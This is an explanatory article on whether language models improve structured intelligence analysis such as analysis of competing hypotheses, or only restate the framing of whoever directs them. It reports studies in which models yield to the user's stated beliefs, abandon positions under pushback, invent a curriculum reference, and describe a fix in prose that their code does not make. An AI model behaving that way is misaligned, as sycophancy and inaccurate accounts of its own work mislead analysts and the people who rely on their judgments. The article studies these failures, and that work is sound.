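# Language models in structured intelligence analysis: better judgment or borrowed framing?

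## What structured analytic techniques are and where a language model enters

A structured analytic technique is a written procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning explicit so that others can check it. Intelligence services use these techniques on questions where the evidence is thin and an adversary may be hiding or faking part of it. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In other techniques, analysts score possible futures or assign someone to argue against a colleague's judgment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now carry out most of the steps in these procedures, but specialists disagree about whether this improves the analysis.

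### Why intelligence services adopted the techniques

Richards Heuer spent 24 years in the CIA's operations directorate before moving to its analytic side in 1975. His part in the dispute over Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some CIA officers took for a Soviet plant, had revived his interest in how anyone can know what is true, which dated from his philosophy degree. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for CIA analysts on what experimental psychologists had learned about judgment from incomplete information. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles. Heuer argues that people handle uncertainty badly and that warning them about their biases does little by itself, so analysts need tools that make them work differently.

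*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, lists the biases that the techniques target. Confirmation bias leads analysts to look for support for what they already believe. In mirror-imaging, they assume that a foreign leader would act as their own leaders would. Anchoring ties later estimates to the first important figure or report, and groupthink discourages dissent within a team. Experts are not immune to these biases, and the confidence that comes with expertise can make the errors worse.

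For years the CIA taught these ideas but didn't require analysts to use them. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis from 1993 to 1996, read its published papers and concluded that about a third had no discernible argument for their judgments and another third had a flawed one. Stronger pressure came from outside the agency. Reviews of the attacks of September 11, 2001 dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI, though RAND noted that analysis had been central too. The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* then required the intelligence agencies to set up a process for "red-team analysis" of their own conclusions, and to make someone responsible for checking whether finished products met proper standards.

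The Iraq weapons assessment did the most to change practice. In October 2002 the US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and held chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion inspectors found neither the program nor the stockpiles. A presidential commission examined the error in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The commission objected that the working hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", after which analysts demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It did not blame them for their initial suspicion, given Iraq's record. Most agencies held, for example, that a shipment of aluminum tubes was meant for uranium centrifuges, although the tubes matched the size and material of those used in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and treated Iraq's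 statement that they were for rockets as a cover story.

Artner and colleagues record that use of the techniques grew in the following years. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which presents the techniques as a way to counter the analyst's "mind-set". A paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center went further and called for analysts to question their assumptions continuously, because tools used only when needed would not be enough for subjects such as terrorism. Britain went through similar reforms. Kristian Gustafson, a British intelligence scholar writing for Centrum Balticum, a think tank on the Baltic region, argues that the techniques are valuable mainly for their transparency, because they let a commander see which assumptions and evidence an assessment rests on. The few tests of whether they also make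 judgments more accurate have produced conflicting results.

### The eight steps of ACH

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the eighth chapter of Heuer's book, starts from the way most analysts work when left alone. They pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. The trouble is that the same evidence often fits other answers equally well. ACH replaces this habit with eight steps:

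1. List the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop only those that positive evidence contradicts. Deception by the adversary is the standard case, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence of itself.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include the analyst's own assumptions, and things that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but are missing.
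3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (N/A) under each hypothesis. The marks show the item's diagnosticity, which is how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is.
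4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or planted.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the rejected ones.
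8. Name in advance the future events that would show the judgment to be mistaken.

In an invented example of the procedure, a country has moved three brigades to a neighbor's border and says they are there for maneuvers. The analyst has two hypotheses, H1 (an attack is being prepared) and H2 (an exercise), and five items of evidence.

| Evidence | H1: attack | H2: exercise |
|---|---|---|
| E1. The army has not called up reservists | I | C |
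| E2. The brigades drew fuel and rations for only five days | I | C |
| E3. Officers' leave for the coming weeks still stands | I | C |
| E4. Field hospitals near the border took delivery of fresh blood | C | I |
| E5. Bridging units moved to a river outside the exercise area | C | I |
| **Inconsistent items** | **3** | **2** |

Three items count against H1 and two against H2, so ACH ranks H2, the exercise, higher. A sixth item, trains carrying tanks toward the border, was dropped at step 4 because it fits both hypotheses.

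The margin is narrow. If the report on officers' leave is out of date and the analyst strikes out E3, the count becomes two against two. If the government wants surprise, it would deliberately keep the leave rosters unchanged, and E3 would no longer be inconsistent with H1. Heuer also warns that the count gives only a rough ranking, since some items weigh more than others. Blood for transfusion spoils within weeks and is little needed in an exercise, so an analyst could reasonably let E4 outweigh two or three of the other rows. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," Heuer writes. For finer work, the analyst can replace the letters with numerical estimates of how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Dividing the estimate for one hypothesis by the estimate for the other gives the likelihood ratio, a numerical measure of diagnosticity.

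Analysts faced almost this choice in October 1973. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who practiced and taught analysis at the CIA for half a century. Davis described how the agency's specialists saw Egypt and Syria mobilize and interpreted the movements as training or as precautions against an Israeli attack. They assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, and the Egyptian government was using deception to encourage that assumption. A decade later, a supervisor told Davis that the team had agreed to raise the alarm when it saw a certain sign, then put it off until a further sign, and then put it off again. By then the war had begun. Step 8 is meant to make such postponement harder.

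### Scenario scoring and red-teaming

Scenario scoring means rating possible futures numerically for likelihood, impact or both, then ranking them. Suppose a team gives a border raid a 40 percent chance and an impact of 3 out of 10, and an invasion a 10 percent chance and an impact of 10. Multiplying the two numbers puts the raid first, at 1.2 against 1.0. If the team raises the chance of invasion to 15 percent, the order flips. Small changes in rough estimates can therefore decide which scenario a policymaker reads first. Artner and colleagues point out that the intelligence agencies treat scenarios as outlines of several futures that policymakers may have to deal with, not as predictions.

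In intelligence analysis, red-teaming means arguing against a judgment to test it. (AI companies use the word differently, for attempts to make a model misbehave.) One common form is devil's advocacy, in which an analyst builds the best case for a view that colleagues have rejected. Davis's essay recommends it after a team has reached a strong consensus and may be growing complacent. The exercise is mainly for the analysts themselves. They usually keep their original judgment, but Davis thought the exercise was still worthwhile if it made them go back over their reasoning, lower their confidence or look for different information.

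### The standards that the products must meet

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the analytic standards for US intelligence products. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007, with revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asks for analysis that is objective, free of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, under which a product should:

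1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgments;
3. separate the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments;
4. include an analysis of alternatives;
5. show its relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed or stayed the same;
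8. make accurate judgments and assessments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

ACH and red-teaming bear most directly on the third and fourth standards. Scenario scoring bears on the second, for which the directive assigns percentages to set phrases: "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent. Reviewers can judge most of the nine standards by reading the product. Accuracy is the exception because it depends on what happens in the world, so a product can score well on its reasoning and still be wrong. The agencies do not try to measure accuracy in their evaluation programs, according to Artner and colleagues.

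### What a language model can do in the procedure

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The user supplies a prompt, which may contain instructions, documents and a question. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the system can search a database, it adds the search results to the same text. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a second run on the same prompt can produce a different matrix. Any word in the prompt can shift the probabilities, so a user's opinion, such as "we think this is an exercise", can affect the answer just as a report from the border can.

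Between them, recent systems cover the whole procedure, though mostly outside intelligence agencies. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, reports that one method for wording an intelligence question, by splitting it into component tasks, improved results by 11.46 percent over ordinary prompting in a Korean-language test. In a case described in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), GPT-based assistants proposed explanations of a crime, and investigators found some of them new and worth pursuing, even if they might turn out wrong. The paper leaves justifying a hypothesis to the human. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes ACH among its methods, marking cells as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable and ranking hypotheses by inconsistency.

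*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for arguing from documents in which a language model both selects evidence and rates it. The model retrieves passages, marks them as supporting or attacking a claim, and proposes additions to the argument. A person must accept each proposal before it enters the agreed argument, and can override the model's marks. The four experts who tried the system came from consulting, product development, law and immunology; intelligence analysis appeared only as a worked scenario. The evidence so far is about whether people can follow and revise such arguments, and does not yet show that analysts reach better judgments with them.

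*Analytica* (2026) uses models for both scoring and writing up. They break a question into propositions, estimate how likely each is to be true and combine the results in a report. *ManiScope* (2026), a tool for investigating cryptocurrency manipulation, uses "skeptical" sub-agents, which are model processes instructed to look for counterevidence and innocent explanations. Other sub-agents look for further evidence in favor of the user's existing hypotheses.

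In all of these systems, a person, here called the director, starts the work by setting the question, supplying the material and instructing the analyst or the model. The director's framing is the wording, hypotheses, evidence and stated expectations with which the work begins. A model can perform each of the seven steps below, and in each it works from something the director has provided.

| Step | What the model can produce | What the framing may already fix |
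|---|---|---|
| Wording the question | A sharper question, or several smaller ones | The topic, and sometimes the expected answer |
| Listing hypotheses | Rival explanations | The hypotheses named in the prompt |
| Selecting evidence | Relevant items from a collection | Which documents the model can reach |
| Rating cells | A mark for each item under each hypothesis | The exact wording of hypotheses and items |
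| Scoring scenarios | Numbers and a ranking | The scenarios, the scale and any earlier figures |
| Arguing the other side | A case against the judgment | Which judgment to attack, and how hard |
| Writing up | A finished assessment | The format and the preferred emphasis |

Human analysts inherit framings too. In an interview cited in Davis's essay, a CIA weapons analyst acknowledged assuming that Iraq had the weapons and sifting the evidence expecting to find a case for each system. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), an engineering study, addresses a similar risk in a team of model agents that looked for the causes of faults in heavy-vehicle software. When the person reporting a fault had offered a theory, the designers gave it to a separate agent so that it would not influence the others. The system used that agent in 6 of 12 cases, and the agent's hypothesis reached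 the final top three each time. In one of those cases, only that agent produced an explanation that the experts accepted, which suggests that a director's theory may survive because it is right.

A theory can survive the analysis on its merits or only because the director put it in the matrix, and the finished matrix looks much the same either way. So the question about language models in structured analysis is whether they improve the judgment by adding hypotheses, evidence and objections that the director lacked, or return the director's own assumptions in a form that looks rigorous.

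## The view that language models make structured analysis better

People who favor language models for structured analysis argue that analysts often skip the techniques because they take too long. An ACH matrix with six hypotheses and forty items of evidence has 240 cells. At two minutes a cell, the ratings alone take eight hours, and the analyst has to revisit them whenever a hypothesis changes or a new report comes in. A model that fills in the matrix in minutes can therefore improve on current practice even if it does worse than a careful analyst with a free week, because the usual alternative is often no structured analysis.

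### Making the techniques cheap enough to use

*LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025), a conference talk for cybersecurity analysts, describes structured analytic techniques (SATs) as hard to learn, hard to teach, best done in teams and too slow. Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, wants software to take over the parts that analysts should do but often can't. The talk cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something once it becomes more efficient. If ACH took a few minutes, analysts might run it on everyday questions as well as the few that justify a week's work. Roberts sets a modest standard for the software, saying it has to be "just better than the best available human."

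The full title of *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) ends with "Apparently Not," but even Dimyanoglu accepts that the techniques take a lot of time and labor. They need trained people working as a group, and private companies rarely have time for this. As a weekend project, Dimyanoglu built a team of AI agents to do the work.

Roberts's own ACH tool takes a complex question from the user and prompts a model for a list of hypotheses, then for evidence for and against each one, and finally for a score for each. The results go into a spreadsheet for a person to review. Roberts tried it on the question of who planted the XZ backdoor, a hidden way into computers through a widely used data-compression program.

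Roberts's tool is quicker than Heuer's procedure partly because, according to the slides, it collects evidence separately for each hypothesis instead of rating every item against all of them. It can therefore miss that an item has no diagnostic value. A second tool, for finding a report's key assumptions, has a similar weakness. Given a report on North Korean IT workers, it listed their involvement in cybercrime as an assumption, but that is closer to the report's subject than to a hidden premise. The slides give no accuracy results for any of the tools.

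An early demonstration in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, kept closer to the original. It gave ChatGPT Heuer's eight steps and asked for an ACH on whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The model's training data ended in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, so the demonstration also had to supply the recent facts.

### The argument from scale

Supporters inside the intelligence world add that people can no longer read all the material. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, says that one US agency that analyzes satellite imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 new data points per second by 2023. Policymakers can also buy analysis from commercial firms, many of which now use AI. The essay proposes that intelligence agencies keep the methods that distinguish them from these competitors and use AI to run them. It calls the testing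 of competing hypotheses "both more important and more achievable" than before, because software can do at scale work that used to take analysts a great deal of labor.

The essay argues that speed is not enough. It warns that the existing standards could become a bureaucratic performance, and it recommends extending them to cover the data, prompts and choice of model behind an AI-assisted judgment. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) gives some indirect support to the essay's confident claims about competing hypotheses. It reports that analysis of alternatives was among the standards on which reviewers rated model-written assessments highest.

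William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article for the agency's own journal, that generative AI is increasing the pressure to overhaul how intelligence agencies work, and that without new investments and policies they could become obsolete before they notice. He was extending an argument he had made three years earlier in *Agile Analysis* (Schlickenmaier, 2023). There he noted that commercial satellite firms had led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and took this as a sign that governments were losing their monopoly on collection. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who build intelligence programs, goes further and argues that AI allows agencies to replace the traditional cycle of tasking, collection, analysis and delivery altogether.

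These arguments are about what agencies need. An agency may have to work faster to keep its readers, but this need doesn't make the faster analysis more accurate.

### What the CIA plans to do

The CIA has already committed to a version of this program. In a speech on April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these assistants will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

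Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the agency plans to put the assistants into all its analytic platforms within two years. It also says that no human was involved in writing the report, which goes further than Defense One's account. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or assesses its quality, so the report shows that the CIA is willing to use the technology but not how well it works.

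Ellis promised that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts." The list of tasks makes that promise harder to keep than it sounds. A key judgment is the main conclusion of an intelligence report, and an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of it already has a conclusion to accept or reject before writing anything. Ellis acknowledged that the CIA's analysts are still working out how to validate and cite such material, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

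IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, proposed a different division of work in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023). Software would read an analyst's draft, point out important evidence the analyst had not considered, and help determine which explanation had the most support. The analyst would still do the analysis and write the report. The announcement gives the example of "Curveball", the fabricator who supplied almost all the US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts had discounted or ignored the evidence against this source. Software that repeatedly showed them such evidence would be a real improvement on the director's framing, and is probably the most attractive version of the optimistic case. IARPA planned nearly four years of development, with a separate team to test whether the reports improved.

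### The Bundeswehr experiment

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested AI tools on a realistic intelligence task at the university of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. They randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's program in intelligence to work with or without the tools. One person dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the tools and 15 without.

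Both groups received the same 50 news articles and had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a store of poison gas belonging to insurgents. About a third of the articles were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas."

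The AI group used deepCOM, a program that answered questions in ordinary language with references to the articles. It also summarized each article and labeled the people, places, organizations and times in it. The control group had the same program with a keyword search and no summaries or labels. Both groups spent 25 minutes answering questions and citing sources, then five minutes rating how probable various statements were and how confident they felt.

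The researchers marked the students' answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who did the same task without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The students' scores therefore measure how closely they matched the experts. If the experts shared a mistaken assumption, a student earned marks for making it too.

The AI group scored more than six and a half points higher overall and had the better average on all but one of the 21 items. The advantage depended on the kind of answer a question needed:

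| Kind of answer | Example | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Short and factual | "Insurgents"; "between 100 and 400" | Highly significant |
| Factual but more complex | "Cruise missiles", launched from warships | Weakly significant |
| Long and argumentative | A reasoned account of unclear evidence | Not significant |

A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. With only 29 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain on the argumentative questions. Both groups also completed fewer answers toward the end, as time ran out. In the experiment, the tools helped people find facts quickly but showed no clear benefit on the questions most like the work ACH is for, where the evidence is ambiguous and the analyst has to argue from it.

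The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts' overall. One statement was that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The experts considered this highly unlikely and the AI group mostly agreed, while the control group rated it only unlikely. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the control group had read fewer of the relevant articles in the time available. The tools did not make people more confident in their judgments, and both groups were less confident than the experts.

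Two of the questions were trick questions to which the correct answer was "none." One asked which other nations had taken part in the later US air strike, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. An analyst filling in an ACH matrix asks many questions of this kind, such as what evidence supports a given hypothesis. A tool that always returns something could give every hypothesis some apparent support, including one that exists only because the director suggested it.

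The researchers suggest that AI may save time because the students worked for 30 minutes and the experts for nearly four hours. The control group also worked for 30 minutes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, is listed at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the researchers declare no commercial or financial relationships that could create a conflict of interest.

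### The Army War College examinations

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four stronger models have since passed the college's oral examination, which is designed for senior officers. Three faculty panels tested ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. The examiners spoke with the models aloud, asked two or three questions from the official list and followed up as they would with a student. The models had no access to the course materials.

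The panels graded integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's 4.333-point scale, equivalent to an A. ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38 and Gemini averaged 3.28, all equivalent to a B-plus. Students need at least a B in every category to pass. ChatGPT received at least one B-minus, but the paper counted it as passing because its combined grades were high enough.

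Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating students. All eight knew they were grading AI, and Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners read anonymous transcripts. The panels also gave noticeably different grades to the same models, so the averages are not precise to the decimal places reported.

The results support the idea that a model can bring knowledge the director lacks to a structured analysis. Claude usually began by identifying the parties and constraints involved, then explained its approach before answering, which is much of what an analyst must do when using a structured technique. The models did less well under questioning in the exam, where they tended to give up a position instead of defending it. Claude replied at once, "Of course. You're right," when told that it had made a planning error. ChatGPT cited a superseded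 procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum.

The paper also describes a war game at the college in which an AI system failed to point planners to Taiwan, a critical factor, because the topic was missing from the scenario's training data. A model that can answer questions about a subject may still not raise it when the director's material leaves it out. The examiners graded how well the models reasoned aloud, so the exam doesn't measure whether their strategic judgments would have turned out to be right.

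### Forecasting and data analysis with an AI assistant

Forecasting offers a firmer test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The best-known trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions* by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the GPT-4 period. In the trial, 991 people made forecasts with the help of an AI assistant. The researchers told one assistant to follow the practices of successful forecasters and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often events of a given kind normally happen). The control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

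Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the well-instructed assistant did better than the biased one, but the biased one still helped. This supports the view that working through a question with a model is useful in itself. It also means that better forecasts don't prove that the assistant reasoned well, since people may have gained from its information or simply from having to think again.

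A more recent experiment tested how much an AI assistant can steer experts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which Herdağdelen and colleagues had expert data analysts work with AI agents and randomly assigned each agent's preferences. The analysts followed those preferences in 86 percent of their choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting, and in 92 percent of their choices about outcome measures alone. An assistant with this much influence could spread analytic habits, good or bad, through an agency very quickly.

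Zhang and Coston also tested what models do with and without a written method. They asked 11 models to build tools that predict risk from records in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. In child welfare, for example, some children look low-risk in the records because a social worker stepped in. A tool that ignores this will underestimate the danger to similar children who get no help. Without guidance, none of the first six models tested accounted for this problem in the child welfare or healthcare cases. Five newer models did so in 23 percent of child welfare responses and 2 percent of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out what to estimate, the assumption required and the procedure to follow, the success rate rose to between 99 and 100 percent.

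This supports the central idea behind structured techniques, that an explicit procedure improves the work, and suggests that models follow one very reliably. But the person writing the prompt already had to know the right procedure. Without guidance, 57 percent of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code, so a reader who checked only the explanation would have been wrongly reassured.

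### Evidence on ACH itself

No published trial appears to have compared the judgments of analysts who used a language model to carry out ACH with those of analysts who worked by hand. The nearest evidence comes from *Before the Action*, which tested models without human analysts. It gave 15 models 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed, and asked them to propose hypotheses. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the paper used the results to rate each model, much as chess players are rated from their games. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons ranked the models in almost the same order.

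In *Before the Action*, the three best models, using no special technique, produced hypotheses that were rated higher than those drawn from the experts' own finished documents. This is the strongest sign so far that a model can add explanations a director might not have thought of. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) also found that leading models often surpassed older or smaller ones in both method and accuracy when a data-analysis question was worded neutrally. However, the ratings in *Before the Action* reflect how well-grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses seemed, and a set can do well on all three without containing the true explanation.

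The benchmark then let the models choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, and apply them in sequence. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model in the ranking, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had ranked second. Across all the models, initial strength had almost no relationship to how much the techniques helped. One cause of the losses may be that the techniques led some models to narrow their list of hypotheses too far. The benchmark did not test ACH separately, so it can't show whether ACH helped or hurt. But the results show that an agency can't expect a strong model to produce better hypotheses just because it follows a structured procedure.

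## The view that language models repeat the director's framing in rigorous form

Skeptics accept that a language model can fill in an ACH matrix in minutes, but they worry that the marks will lean toward whatever the director expected to find and that readers won't be able to tell. When an analyst skips the techniques and goes with a hunch, readers can see that it is a hunch. They will reasonably trust the same hunch more if a model presents it as a matrix, with rival hypotheses across the top, evidence down the side and a count at the bottom.

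### How a model shapes the question

Earlier technology, such as satellites and databases, mostly gave analysts more material and sorted it faster. People still interpreted it, argued with colleagues and wrote up the result. Generative AI can propose hypotheses, pick out patterns and assemble a narrative, so it takes part in the reasoning. According to the skeptical argument, its influence starts well before there is a conclusion to check, because drafting the list of explanations or deciding how to split up the question settles much of what the analysis can find.

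Human colleagues influence one another in this way too. Someone who opens a meeting by remarking that the troop movements look like coercion hasn't argued for anything yet, but the rest of the meeting will probably be about coercion. A model can do this far more often because it is available at every step, can carry earlier exchanges forward, and can do the same for every analyst in an agency. The argument borrows from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, whose theory of distributed cognition treats thinking as spread across people, tools, documents and time. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether models can really think.

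People who hold this view warn that analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and may think they understand a subject because they have read a coherent explanation of it. Under time pressure, analysts may stop interpreting the evidence themselves and merely approve or reject the model's interpretation. Junior analysts may lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them the work. Proponents of this view want safeguards, such as a rule that analysts disclose their prompts. But their predictions come from theory and from research in other fields, not from measurements of intelligence analysts at work.

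The skeptical argument also combines two claims with different implications. The first is that models push everyone toward the most common interpretation. If so, two directors with opposite expectations should get similar matrices from the same file, and a director with an eccentric theory might even benefit from the correction. The second is that models repeat the director's own framing, in which case the two directors should get different matrices, each favoring the hypothesis that director expected. Both claims could be true at different steps, since a model might list conventional hypotheses and then rate the evidence to favor the one the director prefers.

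The wording of a question can frame the answer even when the director states no opinion. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts of legal, medical and financial cases fixed and changed only how the question was built around a possible answer. The answers of nine small and mid-sized open models often changed when the wording did. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from flattery because the model reasons from an assumption in the question instead of fitting its answer to the user's views. A director who asks "Is the exercise a cover for an attack?" has therefore also supplied an assumption that the model may reason from.

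*Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes a slower pressure on analysts. Its author, Edmondson, is a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence and writes about digital platforms in general, without singling out language models. These platforms speed up the work of combining and presenting intelligence, and they reward products that are quick and easy to read. Edmondson argues that this gradually makes it harder for analysts to maintain deep understanding and "epistemic restraint", roughly the willingness to hold back a judgment that the evidence can't support. Nobody intends this effect, and it seldom causes an immediate error that would alert anyone.

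Edmondson calls these pressures selection effects. If managers and readers prefer clean products, those products spread, even though no one has decided to prefer overconfidence. The idea fits ACH closely. A careful analyst who can't tell whether an item counts against a hypothesis may leave the cell blank, and a matrix with many blanks looks unfinished, whereas a model can mark every cell. Edmondson wants analysts to make their choice of posture explicit, to strengthen discipline before failures occur on a large scale. The essay explains why an agency might fail to notice that its matrices had become too tidy, but it gives no reason to expect the marks to favor the director's view.

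### The brigades matrix when the director expects an attack

The invented matrix about three brigades on a border shows how small a lean would be enough to change the result. Three items counted against H1, an attack: no call-up of reservists (E1), fuel and rations for only five days (E2) and no change to officers' leave (E3). Two counted against H2, an exercise: fresh blood at field hospitals (E4) and bridging units outside the exercise area (E5). The exercise was therefore the preferred hypothesis under ACH.

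Likelihood ratios make the same matrix more precise. The ones below compare an attack with an exercise, and all of them are invented. Suppose that each of the three items against H1 has a ratio of 0.5, meaning that it is half as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and that each of the two items against H2 has a ratio of 2. An analyst who considers the hypotheses equally likely at the start has odds of 1 (one to one) and multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

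1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 mean one chance of an attack for every two of an exercise, so the probability of an attack is 1/3. This agrees with the ACH count. (The multiplication assumes that the items are independent once the analyst knows which hypothesis is true. A government staging a deception would break that assumption, because it would fake several signs together.)

Now suppose that the director writes in the prompt that an attack looks imminent. The model reasons that a government seeking surprise would leave the leave rosters alone, and rates E3 as neutral. It adds that regular brigades can open an attack without reservists, and rates E1 as neutral too. Both arguments are respectable, and a human expert might make either of them. The two ratios rise from 0.5 to 1:

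1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 2

The probability of an attack is now 2/3. ACH now favors an attack too, because only one item still counts against it and two count against the exercise. In ICD 203 terms, an attack has gone from "unlikely" to "likely" although no new report has arrived.

A director with the opposite expectation could get the opposite result. The model might rate E4 and E5 as neutral on the grounds that a realistic exercise would include medical supplies and that the bridging units were training separately.

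| Invented ratings | Items against attack | Items against exercise | ACH prefers | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | Exercise | 1/3 |
| E3 neutral | 2 | 2 | Neither | 1/2 |
| E1 and E3 neutral | 1 | 2 | Attack | 2/3 |
| E4 and E5 neutral | 3 | 0 | Exercise | 1/9 |

The procedure can then hide the change. An analyst who follows step 4 of ACH will remove E1 and E3 from the matrix once they are neutral, leaving three rows, two of which point to an attack. A reader who sees only the final matrix will not know that the reservists and the leave rosters once counted against an attack.

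The director can honestly include an expectation of attack in the starting odds. To reach 2/3 with the original ratings, the director would have to start with odds of four to one, an 80 percent belief in an attack before considering the five items. Colleagues could then ask where the 80 percent came from. The director may have a good answer, such as a reliable source whose reports are not in the file, and that information belongs in the starting odds or in a row of its own. If it instead changes the ratings of other evidence, colleagues would not know to ask about it. The director may also count it twice, since combining an 80 percent prior belief with the altered matrix gives odds of eight to one, or 89 percent.

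This only works when the evidence is fairly even. If eight items with a ratio of 0.5 counted against the attack and the two items against the exercise stayed the same, making two of the eight neutral would raise the probability of an attack from about 1.5 percent to about 6 percent, and ACH would still rank the exercise first. But agencies tend to use ACH on close questions, because they don't need a matrix to answer obvious ones.

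### A proof that agreeable evidence creates confidence without knowledge

The matrix shows what would happen if a model leaned toward the director. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines how such a model affects its user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give a user's stated belief more weight than the evidence warrants. The paper treats it as a sampling problem, in which the chatbot chooses examples that fit what the user has said. It assumes an ideal user who has no wish to be proved right and updates every belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Any harm in this analysis therefore comes from the chatbot's choice of evidence and the user's not knowing about that choice.

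In the proof, p(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The steps are:

1. The user sees some initial evidence, d0, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d0).
2. The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. Someone who gives an attack a one-third chance will name it one-third of the time.
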